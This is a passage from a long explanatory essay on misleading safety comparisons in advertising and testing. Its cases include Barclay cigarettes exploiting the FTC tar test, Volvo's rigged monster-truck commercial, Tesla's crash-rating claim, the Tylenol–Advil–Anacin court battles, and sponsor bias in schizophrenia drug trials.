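Gesell relied on the ventilation studies that Barclay's competitors gave the FTC because the FTC's experts found the methods sound, Brown and Williamson had seen most of the data and even videotapes of some tests, and nothing suggested that the competitors had held back other results. He gave almost no weight to the competitors' surveys of how consumers understood the advertisements, because he had reason to believe that the competitors had released only selected parts of them.

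Bork (1985), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, upheld the finding of deception on appeal. He reasoned that a tar figure is meaningful only in comparison with others, so the FTC did not need a survey to show how smokers would read it. But he thought Gesell's order went too far because it would have barred the company from publishing results of a better test without the FTC's permission. Under his ruling, Brown & Williamson could advertise figures from a new test if it included enough figures for competing brands to prevent confusion with the official ratings.

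Documents that came out later show the company had known about the problem from the start. In December 1978 the filter's inventor wrote to colleagues that they seemed to have a cigarette with "low deliveries on machine smoking and much higher deliveries when people smoke it." A plan from March 1980 proposed preparing a design change in case critics attacked the existing design. In December 1981 the company's chairman nonetheless said publicly that it had developed and marketed Barclay honestly. Kozlowski, who published these documents with his colleagues, had been one of the FTC's three experts, and Brown and Williamson had objected to his selection, but the quoted words are the company's own.

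In 1986 Brown and Williamson altered Barclay's filter, and the FTC accepted a tar rating of 3 milligrams. The brand's market share peaked at just over 1.2% in 1981 and was below 0.3% by 1990.

### Why the rivals stopped at Barclay

Reynolds and Philip Morris were right about Barclay, and their studies decided the case. In 1983 the FTC also asked the industry whether the official ratings should take account of compensation in general. Philip Morris, Reynolds and American Brands, the owner of American Tobacco, answered that compensation had nothing to do with the test. Lorillard thought there was too little data to justify a change. Liggett & Myers suggested that the FTC might abolish cigarette testing, because smoking habits could seriously alter the yields and nobody could teach smokers to change their habits.

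Brown and Williamson, which had just lost its 1-milligram rating, proposed replacing exact figures with broad bands such as "low tar" and "ultralow tar." It said the existing system made companies emphasize small differences that might not be real. Philip Morris objected that manufacturers would then make cigarettes with tar levels near the top of each band.

The companies that defended the test had a technical case. Any standard test has to fix one way of smoking, and the FTC had refused to define an average smoker. Smokers compensated for every weak cigarette to some degree, but Barclay's grooves gave it the wrong rank even among cigarettes that people smoked in the same way. Still, smokers bought low-tar brands to take in less tar, and a correct ranking did not help them much if they made up the difference by puffing harder.

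These companies also had a lot to lose. In June 1982, while Barclay was under investigation, Reynolds advertised Now in The Detroit Jewish News (1982) as "the lowest in tar of all brands." The advertisement cited the FTC's December 1981 report, which had also listed Barclay at 1 milligram. Reynolds needed smokers to believe that the report was wrong about Barclay but right about Now. Philip Morris had no reason to bring up its 1975 study of Marlboro Lights. The companies exposed the defect specific to Barclay but kept quiet about the one they shared, as Milgrom and Roberts's work on competing parties would suggest.

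### How the rating became the target

In a March 1982 memo reproduced in SourceWatch's *Barclay cigarette*, three Reynolds employees warned of what might happen if the FTC took no action against Barclay. Other companies would have to copy the filter to protect their sales, and before long someone would sell a cigarette that measured zero tar on the machine but gave a smoker 20, 30 or 40 milligrams. Once such products were on the market, "no manufacturer could survive and resist the marketplace pressure to produce them." The employees offered to supply sketches or prototypes if anyone doubted that such a cigarette could be made.

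They were describing Barclay, but ordinary ventilation had already moved the industry partly in this direction. Two companies could each advertise 5 milligrams of tar, one by removing tar from the smoke and the other by letting the testing machine draw in air. The second company's cigarette tasted stronger because smokers could draw more tar from it. Competition over the advertised figure therefore rewarded the cigarette that did less to reduce the tar smokers inhaled. Pollay and Dewhirst quote a 1981 document from British American Tobacco, Brown and Williamson's parent, advising designers not to spend effort on a cigarette that stopped smokers from compensating.

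Publishing tar figures gave manufacturers a reason to lower them, but the test did not require them to do so by reducing what people inhaled. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The figures were probably more informative to smokers in the 1950s, when few manufacturers had designed their cigarettes around one particular test. By the 1980s, a low rating might mean only that a cigarette had many ventilation holes.

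Advertisers could also use the ratings in calculations that did not make sense for human smokers. American Tobacco claimed that someone would get less tar from ten packs of Carlton, rated at 1 milligram per cigarette, than from one pack of certain brands rated above 10. The claim was correct for cigarettes smoked by a testing machine. The company settled the FTC's charges over the claim in 1995.

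### What smokers believed and whether they quit

Cigarettes rated at 15 milligrams of tar or less had 56% of the American market by 1981. By 2000, more than 85% of the cigarettes sold counted as low in tar. The industry had promoted them heavily. According to a document cited by Pollay and Dewhirst, these brands' share of cigarette advertising rose from 7% in 1972 to 45% in 1977, faster than their sales.

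Most smokers did not know the official figures. In a Philip Morris survey from the 1970s, 89% could not give the tar content of their own brand. They seem to have relied more on the advertising's general message and on words such as "light." Goldberg cites a national telephone survey, published in 2001, in which 80% of respondents thought it took at least two light cigarettes to deliver as much tar as one regular.

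In another survey, by Goldberg and colleagues in 1998, 76% of people who smoked light cigarettes gave lower risk, less tar or less nicotine as a reason. The question listed these answers, which may have raised the number. The industry preferred to cite a 1975 government survey in which about 41% of smokers said that all cigarettes were probably about equally dangerous. Goldberg replied that most of those people smoked regular cigarettes and had a motive to believe this.

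It is harder to show that light cigarettes kept people smoking. The companies did present them as an alternative to quitting. *The Lessons of “Light” and “Low Tar” Cigarettes* (2003), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, quotes a Lorillard advertisement in which a smoker decides "to either quit or smoke True" and chooses True. According to one industry document, ultra-low-tar cigarettes relieved guilt and provided "an excuse not to quit." These documents show what the companies hoped for, but they are weaker evidence of what smokers would have done without light cigarettes.

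*Taking Ad-Vantage of Lax Advertising Regulation in the USA and Canada* (Anderson, Pollay and Ling, 2006) summarizes research which found that smokers often switched to low-tar cigarettes as a step toward quitting, but that switching did not make them more likely to quit. One study suggested that it made them less likely to. Among people who had ever smoked, the share who had quit also leveled off as low-tar brands took over the market.

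All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned smokers at random to light or regular cigarettes and counted who quit. People who switched to lights may have worried more about their health, which would make them more likely to quit anyway, or they may already have tried to quit and failed. The national trend is even weaker evidence, because many other things changed in the same years.

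The evidence about disease also changed. When the FTC decided in the 1980s to keep its test, it could point to signs that lower tar had reduced lung cancer deaths. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design between 1950 and the mid-1980s had led to an important decrease in disease. The institute also called it deceptive to market low-tar cigarettes as less risky. If the review was right, Calfee was wrong to believe that lung cancer deaths had fallen roughly in proportion to tar.

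Some older studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered cigarettes. *Illusion of filtration*, a study of industry documents, points out that these studies did not adjust for other changes in cigarettes, such as how much tobacco they contained.

### The FTC withdraws its approval

The FTC closed its laboratory in 1987, mainly to save money. The tobacco industry's laboratory took over the testing using the FTC's method, and an FTC contractor made unannounced visits. In the late 1990s the agency proposed a new test that would give each cigarette a range of yields, as CancerNetwork's *FTC wants new cigarette tests* reported, but the old method stayed in use.

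In the 2006 racketeering judgment, Judge Gladys Kessler also ordered the companies to stop using "light," "low tar" and similar words, but their appeal delayed the order.

By then the companies were also using the official test to defend themselves in court. When smokers of light cigarettes sued Philip Morris, it told the Supreme Court that the FTC had required companies to disclose the ratings and had authorized them to use words such as "light" as shorthand for the results. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Leibowitz* (2008) called this wrong and said that companies should not be able to wrap misleading ratings "in a cloak of government sponsorship." That November the FTC voted 4–0 to withdraw its 1966 guidance, so companies could no longer present their figures as the results of an FTC-approved test.

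In 2009 Congress banned the words "light," "low" and "mild" from cigarette packs and advertising, effective June 2010, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. The law did not require manufacturers to close the air holes, and it let them choose the color of the pack. Market research from decades earlier had found that smokers took a white pack as a sign of low tar and thought the same cigarette tasted stronger in a red pack.

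## Volvo's safety record and its rigged crash demonstration

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo began fitting its cars with the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed. The belt crosses the lap and chest, so in a crash the pelvis and ribs take the load rather than the soft abdomen. Volvo held the patent but let other carmakers use the design.

Sharing the patent looks like credible evidence that Volvo cared about safety, because the company gave up license fees and helped its competitors make safer cars. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, found in *Highway Safety* (1995) that seat belts greatly reduce the risk of injury, and that an air bag alone protects less than a belt alone. But by the 1980s other makers' cars had three-point belts too, so the invention was no longer a reason to think a Volvo was safer than its rivals.

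### How safe the cars were

Better evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, who save money when fewer people get hurt in any make of car. IIHS compared the 134 most popular models of 1984 to 1988 by road deaths from 1985 to 1989. According to Deseret News' *Report lists Volvo wagon as safest car in America*, the Volvo 240 station wagon ranked best and the Chevrolet Corvette worst. A reader's comment under The Truth About Cars' *IIHS* (2015) quotes the rates from a GAO footnote as 0.5 deaths per 10,000 registered cars for the Volvo and 4.7 for the Corvette.

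Volvo did well again in a 1994 list that set the average death rate at 100. The Los Angeles Times' *Cars* puts the four-door 240 at 0, the larger 740 and 760 at 18, and the Corvette at 327.

A model can score zero by luck, so the score does not mean that nobody could die in the car. Under its current rules, IIHS will rate a model with as few as 100,000 vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year. The recent average is 37 driver deaths per million vehicle years, so for a model of average safety, the expected number of driver deaths in 100,000 vehicle years is 3.7. Such a model would have none about one time in 40 by chance.

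The larger problem is that death rates also depend on who drives the car. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1994) found that the driver matters far more than the car in predicting crashes. The odds of a 20-year-old having a single-vehicle crash without a rollover were about four times those of a 50-year-old. According to *Environment, roadway, and vehicle*, a textbook chapter from Science Serving Society, even a sixfold gap between models is too large for engineering to explain. The gap between the Corvette and the Volvo was more than ninefold. Few of the cautious people with families who bought Volvo station wagons would have considered a Corvette.

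In IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), midsize wagons had 27 driver deaths per million vehicle years and ordinary midsize cars had 67, even after IIHS adjusted for drivers' age and sex. IIHS thinks the difference is most likely due to how people drive them.

Volvo has not always led these lists. FenderBender's *Volvo Models Dropped from IIHS List of Safest Vehicles* describes a later list with no Volvo among the safest models. In the 2026 figures, the four-wheel-drive XC60 and XC90 each had a rate of 7, compared with 17 for midsize luxury SUVs as a group. Volvo drivers did die unusually rarely in the late 1980s, and the cars were probably part of the reason, but we cannot tell from these figures how much they contributed.

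### The "Bear Foot" advertisement

Volvo had long advertised how strong its cars were. A 1971 advertisement showed a stack of Volvos resting on the roof of the bottom car, and a later advertisement put a truck on top of a Volvo. The Autopian's *Crushing A Reputation* points out that the suspension of the car under the truck had not sunk at all, so somebody had presumably propped it up.

The idea for the 1990 campaign came from a September 1988 show in Vermont, where a monster truck drove over a row of cars and reportedly failed to crush a Volvo. Volvo's advertising agency, Scali, McCabe, Sloves, decided to recreate the event for the camera.

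The crew filmed the demonstration in Austin, Texas, on June 12, 1990, in front of 400 hired spectators. Time's *Advertising* reported that the six-ton truck, Bear Foot, at first crushed everything in its path, including a Volvo. The crew then strengthened the remaining Volvos. According to the Texas attorney general, Jim Mattox, they used three Volvos in all and braced the roofs first with wooden beams and later with steel. They also removed roof supports from the other cars so that they would collapse easily.

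The commercial ran on national cable television from October 8. Its voice-over presented the filming as a car-crushing exhibition that a Volvo 240 had ruined, and quoted the truck's driver: "I tried everything. The darn thing just wouldn't give." The slogan was "a car you can believe in" (Baue, *Volvo Cars of North America*). A print version showed an intact Volvo among the wrecks of what looked like two Fords, an Audi, a Dodge and a Plymouth. The advertisement therefore compared Volvo's safety with that of makes readers could recognize.

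Even without the rigging, the demonstration would have been a poor comparison. The Autopian identifies the crushed cars as models such as the Ford Pinto and Maverick, which Ford had stopped making by 1980, so no one buying a new car in 1990 could have chosen one over a Volvo. Being run over by a monster truck is also an accident that kills very few drivers. A strong roof does help in a rollover, but the advertisement did not show how well the Volvo protected people in frontal and side crashes, which injure many more people.

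Some spectators were angry about what they had seen, and Mattox received a tip and sued. Volvo withdrew the advertisements about three weeks after the first broadcast. In early November it agreed to pay Texas $316,250 for the investigation, and it bought space in 19 Texas newspapers, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* to apologize. Mattox called the event "a hoax and a sham." William Hoover, a senior vice president of Volvo's American company, conceded that the advertisements were "pretty outrageous."

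Hoover also said, according to Deseret News, that the commercial dramatized a real event in Vermont and that Volvo had learned only about a week earlier that the agency and the production company had altered the cars. Mattox replied that labeling the commercial a dramatization would not have made it legal in Texas. A comment under the Autopian article, signed with the name of the commercial's director, says instead that the client and the agency's producer had asked for the reinforcement, that the crew welded in the open, and that everyone expected to add a disclaimer. Nobody has verified that the director wrote the comment, and if he did, he had a motive to share the blame.

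### The settlement and the sales figures

Accounts give different years for the federal settlement because it had two stages. In August 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo, Agency Fined $150,000 Each for TV Ad* reported that Volvo and Scali had each agreed to pay $150,000, without admitting guilt, under a proposed agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The orders, which also barred both companies from similar misrepresentations, became final in 1992, and the FTC's *1992 Annual Report* (1992) lists them among that year's cases.

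The FTC had never before made an advertising agency pay for a deceptive advertisement. By then, Scali had lost the Volvo account. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the newspaper that carmakers could get away with almost any claim and that Volvo was caught only because its conduct was so flagrant.

Some people argue that the affair did Volvo no harm. A commenter on the Autopian article quotes a claim that monthly sales of the 240 rose 19% in November 1990 and another 38% in December. The commenter attributes this to an interview with Bob Austin, a retired Volvo public relations manager who had handled the scandal.

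The figures may be right, but they come from someone with a stake in how people remember the episode, and they cover only one model for two months. If both are increases on the month before, December's sales were 64% above October's. A discount, a delivery of new stock or ordinary year-end buying could produce that increase. A useful comparison would include sales of Volvo's other models, sales of similar cars, and sales in the same months of other years. Even a real increase might mean only that buyers already trusted Volvo for reasons unrelated to the truck.

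### What is wrong with faking proof of something true

Volvo's conclusion was at least partly right. Soon after the scandal, IIHS published the rankings in which the 240 wagon had the lowest death rate. Someone who bought one because of the advertisement got a car in which few people died, so it is fair to ask what that buyer lost by being misled.

The Supreme Court had considered a similar question 25 years earlier, in a case about shaving cream. Colgate-Palmolive's commercials for Rapid Shave showed a razor shaving sandpaper clean moments after someone applied the cream. Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking, and the "sandpaper" on screen was plexiglass with sand stuck to it. Colgate had a practical excuse for the prop, since real sandpaper looked like plain colored paper on television at the time. It argued that buyers care whether a product works,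 not how a commercial demonstrates it.

Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, held that the commercial was deceptive even if the cream worked as shown and Colgate had confirmed this with a genuine experiment. The commercial told viewers that they were seeing the proof for themselves and need not take the seller's word. He compared this to inventing a testimonial from a respected source for a good product. Advertisers could still use props, such as mashed potato in place of ice cream that would melt under the lights, as long as they did not offer the prop as evidence.

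A rigged crash test gives viewers no evidence about whether a Volvo's roof is stronger than its rivals' roofs. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. In a genuine test, the Volvo might be the only car not crushed 90% of the time if its roof is stronger and 10% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing that result should raise the viewer's estimate to 90%. In a rigged test the Volvo always wins, so the result should leave the estimate at 50%. A viewer who believes the rigged test was genuine will still move to 90%, which is closer to the truth if the roof really is stronger.

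Rigged demonstrations also hurt honest carmakers, who get less credit for real tests. If viewers know that one in five crash demonstrations is rigged but cannot tell which, a successful demonstration should raise their estimate only to about 77%.

During the Austin filming, the truck crushed an unaltered Volvo, which viewers of the advertisement never saw. This contradicts what the commercial showed, though it does not mean that Volvos were unsafe or even weaker than the other cars. Volvo's supporters cite later shows as vindication, but the results were mixed. At a rematch within days of the settlement, the Volvos held up well at first, but the truck won after a few passes. At another show, the truck broke its drive shaft, according to the same comment that gives the sales figures.

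So a company can offer dishonest evidence for a true conclusion, just as the cigarette makers used honest measurements to support a false one.

### Crash tests that compare every car in the same way

Public crash tests inform buyers better than a carmaker's own demonstration. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has tested new cars for consumers since 1979. It crashes them with dummies inside, uses the dummies' instruments to estimate the chance of serious injury, and gives each car up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs its own tests. Both publish bad results as well as good ones, so a carmaker cannot hide a low score.

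The tests seem to have made cars safer as well as informing buyers. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), a separate report on the government's tests, noted that annual road deaths fell from more than 50,000 in 1980 to fewer than 40,000 in 1992, while cars did better in frontal tests. GAO believed that carmakers' efforts to score well had made their cars safer, though it could not be certain that the tests were a cause. Many other things affect road deaths, including seat belt use and drunk driving.

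A frontal crash test leaves out the weight of the other vehicle. In the IIHS version, a car runs into a fixed barrier at 40 miles per hour, so it absorbs only the energy of its own motion, roughly as if it had hit an identical car head-on. The table compares a 3,000-pound car and a 6,000-pound one, assuming vehicles do not bounce apart after a collision.

| Crash at 40 mph | Change in the light car's speed | Change in the heavy car's speed |
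|---|---|---|
| Each hits a fixed barrier | 40 mph | 40 mph |
| They hit each other head-on | 53 mph | 27 mph |

The cars could earn the same rating against the barrier, but if they hit each other, the light car's driver would undergo twice the change in speed that the heavy car's driver would. IIHS therefore says its ratings are useful for comparing vehicles of similar size, but not a small car with an SUV.

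Death rates do allow that comparison. In the 2026 figures, minicars had 158 driver deaths per million vehicle years and very large SUVs had 20. But death rates also depend on who is driving, and they are published too late for someone buying a new model. IIHS needs several years of death data to calculate them, and its 2026 report covered 2023 models.

Neither a car's star rating nor its own drivers' death rate shows how dangerous it is to other people. For every million vehicle years, 24 drivers of very large pickups died, well below average, but crashes involving these trucks killed 110 drivers of other vehicles. A company could truthfully advertise such a truck as safe for its owner even though it made the road more dangerous for everyone else.

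### Tesla's claim about the Model 3

On October 7, 2018, Tesla announced that its Model 3 had the "lowest probability of injury of any vehicle ever tested by NHTSA." Tesla had ranked cars by the injury estimates behind NHTSA's star ratings. Fox Business' *Tesla Model 3* put the chance of significant injury in a serious crash at just under 6% for the Model 3, just over 6% for the Model S and close to 7% for the Model X. Four days after the announcement, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that a Tesla was "objectively much safer in a crash than all other cars" by NHTSA's calculations.

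NHTSA does not rank cars within a star rating. In a cease-and-desist letter to Musk on October 17, its chief counsel wrote that it was "impossible to say" from the frontal results or overall scores whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star cars (CBS News, 2019). The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers 'Misleading' Safety Information* explains that the agency objected to Tesla comparing vehicles whose weights differed by more than 250 pounds. NHTSA's advertising guidelines warn against such comparisons.

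Tesla's three cars show why weight matters. The Model X came third in Tesla's ranking, behind the Model 3, but it is more than 1,000 pounds heavier. If the two met head-on, the Model X would change speed less, so its driver might well be safer than the Model 3's driver.

The objection applies mainly to Tesla's comparisons with heavier vehicles, and "any vehicle ever tested" included many of those. A Model 3 that scored better than a lighter car would probably also protect its driver better if the two collided, because its extra weight would also help. Tesla could have said that the Model 3 had the best score among cars of about its weight, if that was true, and NHTSA would have had much less to object to.

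Anyone could look up the numbers and see what was wrong with Tesla's comparison, because it used real results from a test Tesla did not run. Exposing the Volvo commercial depended on someone who had been in Austin coming forward. But Tesla still had little reason to withdraw its claim. NHTSA asked the FTC to investigate whether Tesla's statements were deceptive, and Tesla replied on October 31 that it saw no reason to remove them. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the letters became public only in August 2019, when PlainSite, a legal transparency group, posted documents it had obtained through a freedom of information request. The claim was still on Tesla's website at that time.

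## Drug makers compare the safety of their products

Tesla took its numbers from government crash tests. Makers of nonprescription painkillers had no common safety score to quote, and none of their drugs was the safest in every respect. Two of these companies, American Home Products (AHP) and Johnson & Johnson, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s in court over what each could say about the other.

### Stomachs and livers

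Aspirin relieves pain by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that sensitize nerve endings and inflame joints. But prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, keep blood flowing to the kidneys and help blood clot, so aspirin can cause ulcers, kidney trouble and prolonged bleeding. Ibuprofen works the same way and has the same kinds of side effects, though it is much easier on the stomach.

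Acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, has little effect on prostaglandins outside the brain and spinal cord, so it does little harm to the stomach. But a large overdose can destroy the liver, and heavy drinkers are at particular risk.

The maker of Tylenol could therefore truthfully warn about stomach damage, and the maker of an ibuprofen pill could truthfully warn about overdoses. Buyers could not easily learn from experience about the risks each company left out, since a person can have an ulcer without feeling it. According to findings published by the Federal Trade Commission (1981) in a case about Anacin, AHP's mixture of aspirin and caffeine, using a painkiller reinforced the image created by advertising more often than it corrected it. AHP had spent about $210 million between 1960 and 1970 advertising Anacin as better than aspirin at relieving pain, although aspirin was its only painkilling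 ingredient.

### What viewers heard in the Anacin commercial

Tylenol overtook Anacin in tablet sales in the summer of 1976. That November, American Home Products (AHP), which made Anacin, began telling viewers in a commercial that "your body knows the difference" between the two, and that Anacin reduced inflammation while Tylenol did not. McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Tylenol, complained to the television networks. AHP sued to establish that the commercial was lawful, and McNeil countersued under the Lanham Act.

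The commercial never said outright that Anacin was the better painkiller, and AHP argued that the commercial claimed an advantage only for pain with inflammation. Stewart (1977), in *American Home Prod. Corp. v. Johnson and Johnson*, used tests by two market research firms to find out what people had understood.

| Test | People | Message they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Special screening of the commercial | 250 | 31% said Anacin was better in some way, 1% that it worked faster |
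| Telephone interviews the day after a broadcast | 61 | About a third said Anacin worked faster |
| Interviews about a magazine version | 43 | About 75% said Anacin was better for some kinds of pain |

Judge Stewart trusted the screening more than the telephone interviews because many people on the telephone seemed to be describing what they expected an Anacin commercial to say. He concluded that viewers heard a general claim of better pain relief, but that McNeil had not proved that the commercial also implied faster relief.

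The case's one dispute about safety concerned a magazine advertisement that said "Millions take Anacin with no upset stomach." McNeil argued that readers would think Anacin never upset the stomach. Three of the 43 people interviewed reported a message of that kind, but so did three of the 61 television viewers, whose commercial had not mentioned stomachs. The television viewers were an accidental control group, showing that a few people will report almost any message about a familiar brand, and McNeil lost the point.

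Stewart then ruled that AHP's implied claims of better pain relief were false, because nearly all the controlled trials had found aspirin and acetaminophen equally good at relieving pain, including pain with inflammation. He could not tell whether ordinary doses of Anacin reduced inflammation in the conditions the advertisements listed, because nobody had done adequate studies. He barred AHP from combining claims about inflammation with claims of better pain relief.

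AHP appealed, arguing that a court could not forbid a true statement just because consumers had misunderstood it. In *American Home Products Corp. v. Johnson & Johnson* (1978), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit replied that the wording was ambiguous, so nobody could call it true before settling what it meant. Otherwise, the court reasoned, an advertiser could use innuendo to escape scrutiny "precisely when protection against such sophisticated deception is most needed." The decision became a leading precedent for using consumer surveys to establish implied claims. By 1980, when the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided another lawsuit between the companies, *McNeilab, Inc. v. American Home Products Corp.*, AHP no longer contested that the two ingredients were equally potent.

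### Tylenol's checklist

In the 1980s AHP won approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell ibuprofen without a prescription, under the name Advil. McNeil, which had tried and failed to get a license for ibuprofen, then urged the FDA to require warnings about ulcers and kidney trouble on Advil. When the FDA refused, McNeil took its case to doctors and the public.

Conner (1987), in *American Home Products Corp. v. Johnson & Johnson*, quotes the internal plan for this campaign. One McNeil manager wanted to achieve ibuprofen's "unsafe positioning by linking its side effects profile to that of aspirin." Yet in September 1984, while the campaign was running, McNeil was confidentially asking the FDA to approve its own ibuprofen pill. It told the agency that ibuprofen was only one fifth to one half as irritating to the stomach as aspirin.

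The main exhibit was a folder for doctors with a checklist of 17 side effects. A check mark meant that a side effect occurred, an asterisk meant that it was relatively rare, and a blank suggested that it did not occur. Ibuprofen had 16 check marks, aspirin had 13, and Extra-Strength Tylenol had one. Judge Conner went through the list after a four-week trial:

| Side effect | Aspirin | Ibuprofen | Tylenol | Judge's finding |
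|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness, nervousness, headache, drowsiness | Rare | Occurs | Rare | False |
| Stomach and gut damage | Occurs | Occurs | Mostly blank | Misleading, because ibuprofen is much safer than aspirin |
| Prolonged bleeding | Occurs | Occurs | Blank | Correct |
| Allergic reactions | Occurs | Occurs | Rare | Correct |
| Kidney trouble | Occurs | Occurs | Blank | Misleading, because it exaggerated Tylenol's advantage |
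| Interactions with other drugs | Occurs | Occurs | Rare | Correct |
| Liver damage | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Misleading omission |

The finding about dizziness and the other effects in the first row was based on 13 placebo-controlled trials, seven of which McNeil had sponsored. Across all 13, slightly fewer of these effects occurred with ibuprofen than with acetaminophen, but the difference was not statistically significant. McNeil offered no evidence that ibuprofen was worse than aspirin in this respect.

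McNeil pointed out that a footnote defined a check mark as showing "occurrence only," not how often the side effect occurred. Conner answered that the table was meant to compare the drugs. A reader who saw a check mark for one drug and an asterisk for another would conclude that the first was worse, despite the footnote.

On the liver, McNeil argued that an advertiser need not list its own product's disadvantages. Conner thought this was probably right for ordinary advertising, such as a carmaker's table of standard equipment. But he held health claims to a higher standard, and McNeil had called its checklist a comparison of "safety profiles," so doctors would assume it covered every important difference.

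He nonetheless let McNeil go on saying that Tylenol had a "safety profile superior to both aspirin and ibuprofen," which he considered either true or tolerable puffery. McNeil therefore had to stop making several specific claims that the evidence could contradict, but could still make the broad claim that summed them up.

### A rotten apple and two slanted surveys

McNeil also ran a medical journal advertisement showing an apple with a rotten spot. The headline read "Aspirin and Ibuprofen: The Closer You Look ..." The text below warned of stomach irritation and allergic reactions from both drugs and gave four supporting points, only one of which mentioned ibuprofen. Conner found every statement literally correct.

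Each company commissioned a survey of doctors to show what the advertisement implied. In AHP's survey, 46% said the advertisement presented aspirin and ibuprofen as equally or about equally likely to cause ulcers. In McNeil's, 52% said it presented the risk of stomach irritation as neither "the same" nor "different." Neither survey included an accurate answer choice, such as that both drugs can irritate the stomach but the advertisement does not compare how often. McNeil also left out the option "similar," which many doctors might have chosen.

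Conner wrote that the people who drafted the survey questions were "more likely knaves than fools." He set both surveys aside, read the advertisement himself and concluded that it unfairly equated the two drugs. Ten years after Stewart's ruling, the companies had learned to design surveys to win lawsuits, much as cigarette makers had designed cigarettes for a testing machine.

Small differences in wording mattered in the consumer advertising. Conner objected to an advertisement that mentioned "the stomach irritation you can get with aspirin or the ibuprofen pain relievers," because "the" implied that both drugs caused the same irritation. He accepted a commercial that said Tylenol did not irritate the stomach the way "aspirin or even ibuprofen can," because "even" implied that ibuprofen was the milder of the two. He also ruled that McNeil could not say that no stronger painkiller than Tylenol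 was available without a prescription, since Advil worked better on severe pain.

AHP had made false claims too. It told doctors that Advil interacted with fewer drugs than acetaminophen did. The evidence suggested the opposite, and AHP's own expert admitted that the claim had no credible support. A footnote cited "data on file," which turned out to mean the books in AHP's medical library. AHP also advertised its own acetaminophen brand, Anacin-3, by saying that hospitals recommended "acetaminophen, the aspirin-free pain reliever in Anacin-3." The hospitals actually used Tylenol. McNeil had a fair survey of how people understood this advertisement. When asked in an open question which painkiller the advertisement said doctors were recommending, 44% of people answered Anacin-3.

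Some claims held up in court on weak evidence. AHP had mailed free Anacin-3 to 250,000 doctors and dentists, and 108,000 of them sent back a card for more. In a sample of 404, 65% said they had recommended Anacin-3, so AHP applied that rate to the 108,000 and advertised that 70,000 had recommended it. Conner accepted the calculation, although he thought most of them had probably just passed on the free samples.

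He found seven violations by McNeil and three by AHP. He ordered both to stop but discouraged them from seeking damages, because both had misled the public and neither could reliably prove what it had lost. The lawsuits continued, and a year later Kaufman, an appeals court judge, wrote that the two companies had given the federal courts "a substantial headache."

In arguing against each other, the rivals produced the clinical trials, internal memos and experts that Conner needed for a balanced account of the three drugs. But few buyers of painkillers read court rulings, and the advertisements had been running for years.

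### What the attacks did to the market

Painkiller brands were still attacking one another two decades later. Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2016), in *Push-me pull-you*, studied television advertising for the main American brands from 2001 to 2005. One of the economists had coded thousands of commercials by whether they compared the product with another and, if so, which one. The working-paper version, *Push-Me Pull-You* (2015), counts 4,506 separate advertisements and gives the spending behind them.

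About two thirds of the $483 million that the brands spent on comparative advertising targeted Tylenol, the market leader. Such ads made up 66% of Advil's television spending and 76% of Aleve's, but only 19% of Tylenol's. This partly resembles the cigarette market, where the leaders avoided fear advertising, but Advil and Aleve were large brands too.

The economists did not measure damage by watching sales fall after an attack. They inferred it from what the companies chose to spend, assuming that each company advertised until the last dollar earned back exactly a dollar. An attack helps the attacker by improving its own image and by driving away some of the target's customers. Many of those customers then go to a third brand or stop buying painkillers, so the target must lose a good deal before the attack pays. The main estimates for one more dollar of advertising were these:

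| Extra dollar spent on | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Advil attacking Tylenol | Tylenol loses about $2 |
| Tylenol attacking Bayer | Bayer loses about $1.30 |
| Aleve attacking Tylenol | Advil, a bystander, gains 33 cents |
| Tylenol praising itself | Competitors lose 3 to 18 cents each |

In a simulated ban on naming competitors, every brand's profits rose, Tylenol's by nearly $2 million a month, while prices and market shares barely changed. Much like the cigarette makers of 1953, the companies would all have gained from a truce that each was tempted to break.

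The exact figures depend heavily on the model, and some of the estimates are very imprecise. The study covers comparisons of strength and speed as well as safety, and it does not assess which were true. A commercial that warns about a real risk of stomach bleeding may hurt the targeted company but help its customers. Anderson and colleagues leave this question to later research and do not recommend a general ban.

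### How sponsors win drug trials

Companies that sell prescription drugs usually have to persuade doctors, who expect to see clinical trials. A trial is better evidence than an image in an advertisement, but the company that wants to make the comparison often pays for the trial and helps design it.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. Of the 42 reports it covered, 33 had company funding. For the 30 sponsored trials with usable abstracts, Heres and colleagues hid the drugs' names and doses and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favored. The abstracts favored the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials (90%). Among the peer-reviewed articles, 19 of 21 favored the sponsor's drug.

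If each abstract had been equally likely to favor either drug, 27 or more would have favored the sponsor's drug only about once in 240,000 tries. Sponsors could have achieved this without rigging anything, by paying only for comparisons they expected to win. But that cannot explain why trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid.

Two of the researchers then read the full reports, knowing who the sponsors were, and looked for choices that could have biased the results without anyone inventing data.

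- **Dose.** Risperidone causes more tremor and stiffness at high doses without working better. Its manufacturer tested 2 to 6 milligrams a day in some trials, while competitors' trials allowed up to 12. Trials of olanzapine often stopped at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose.
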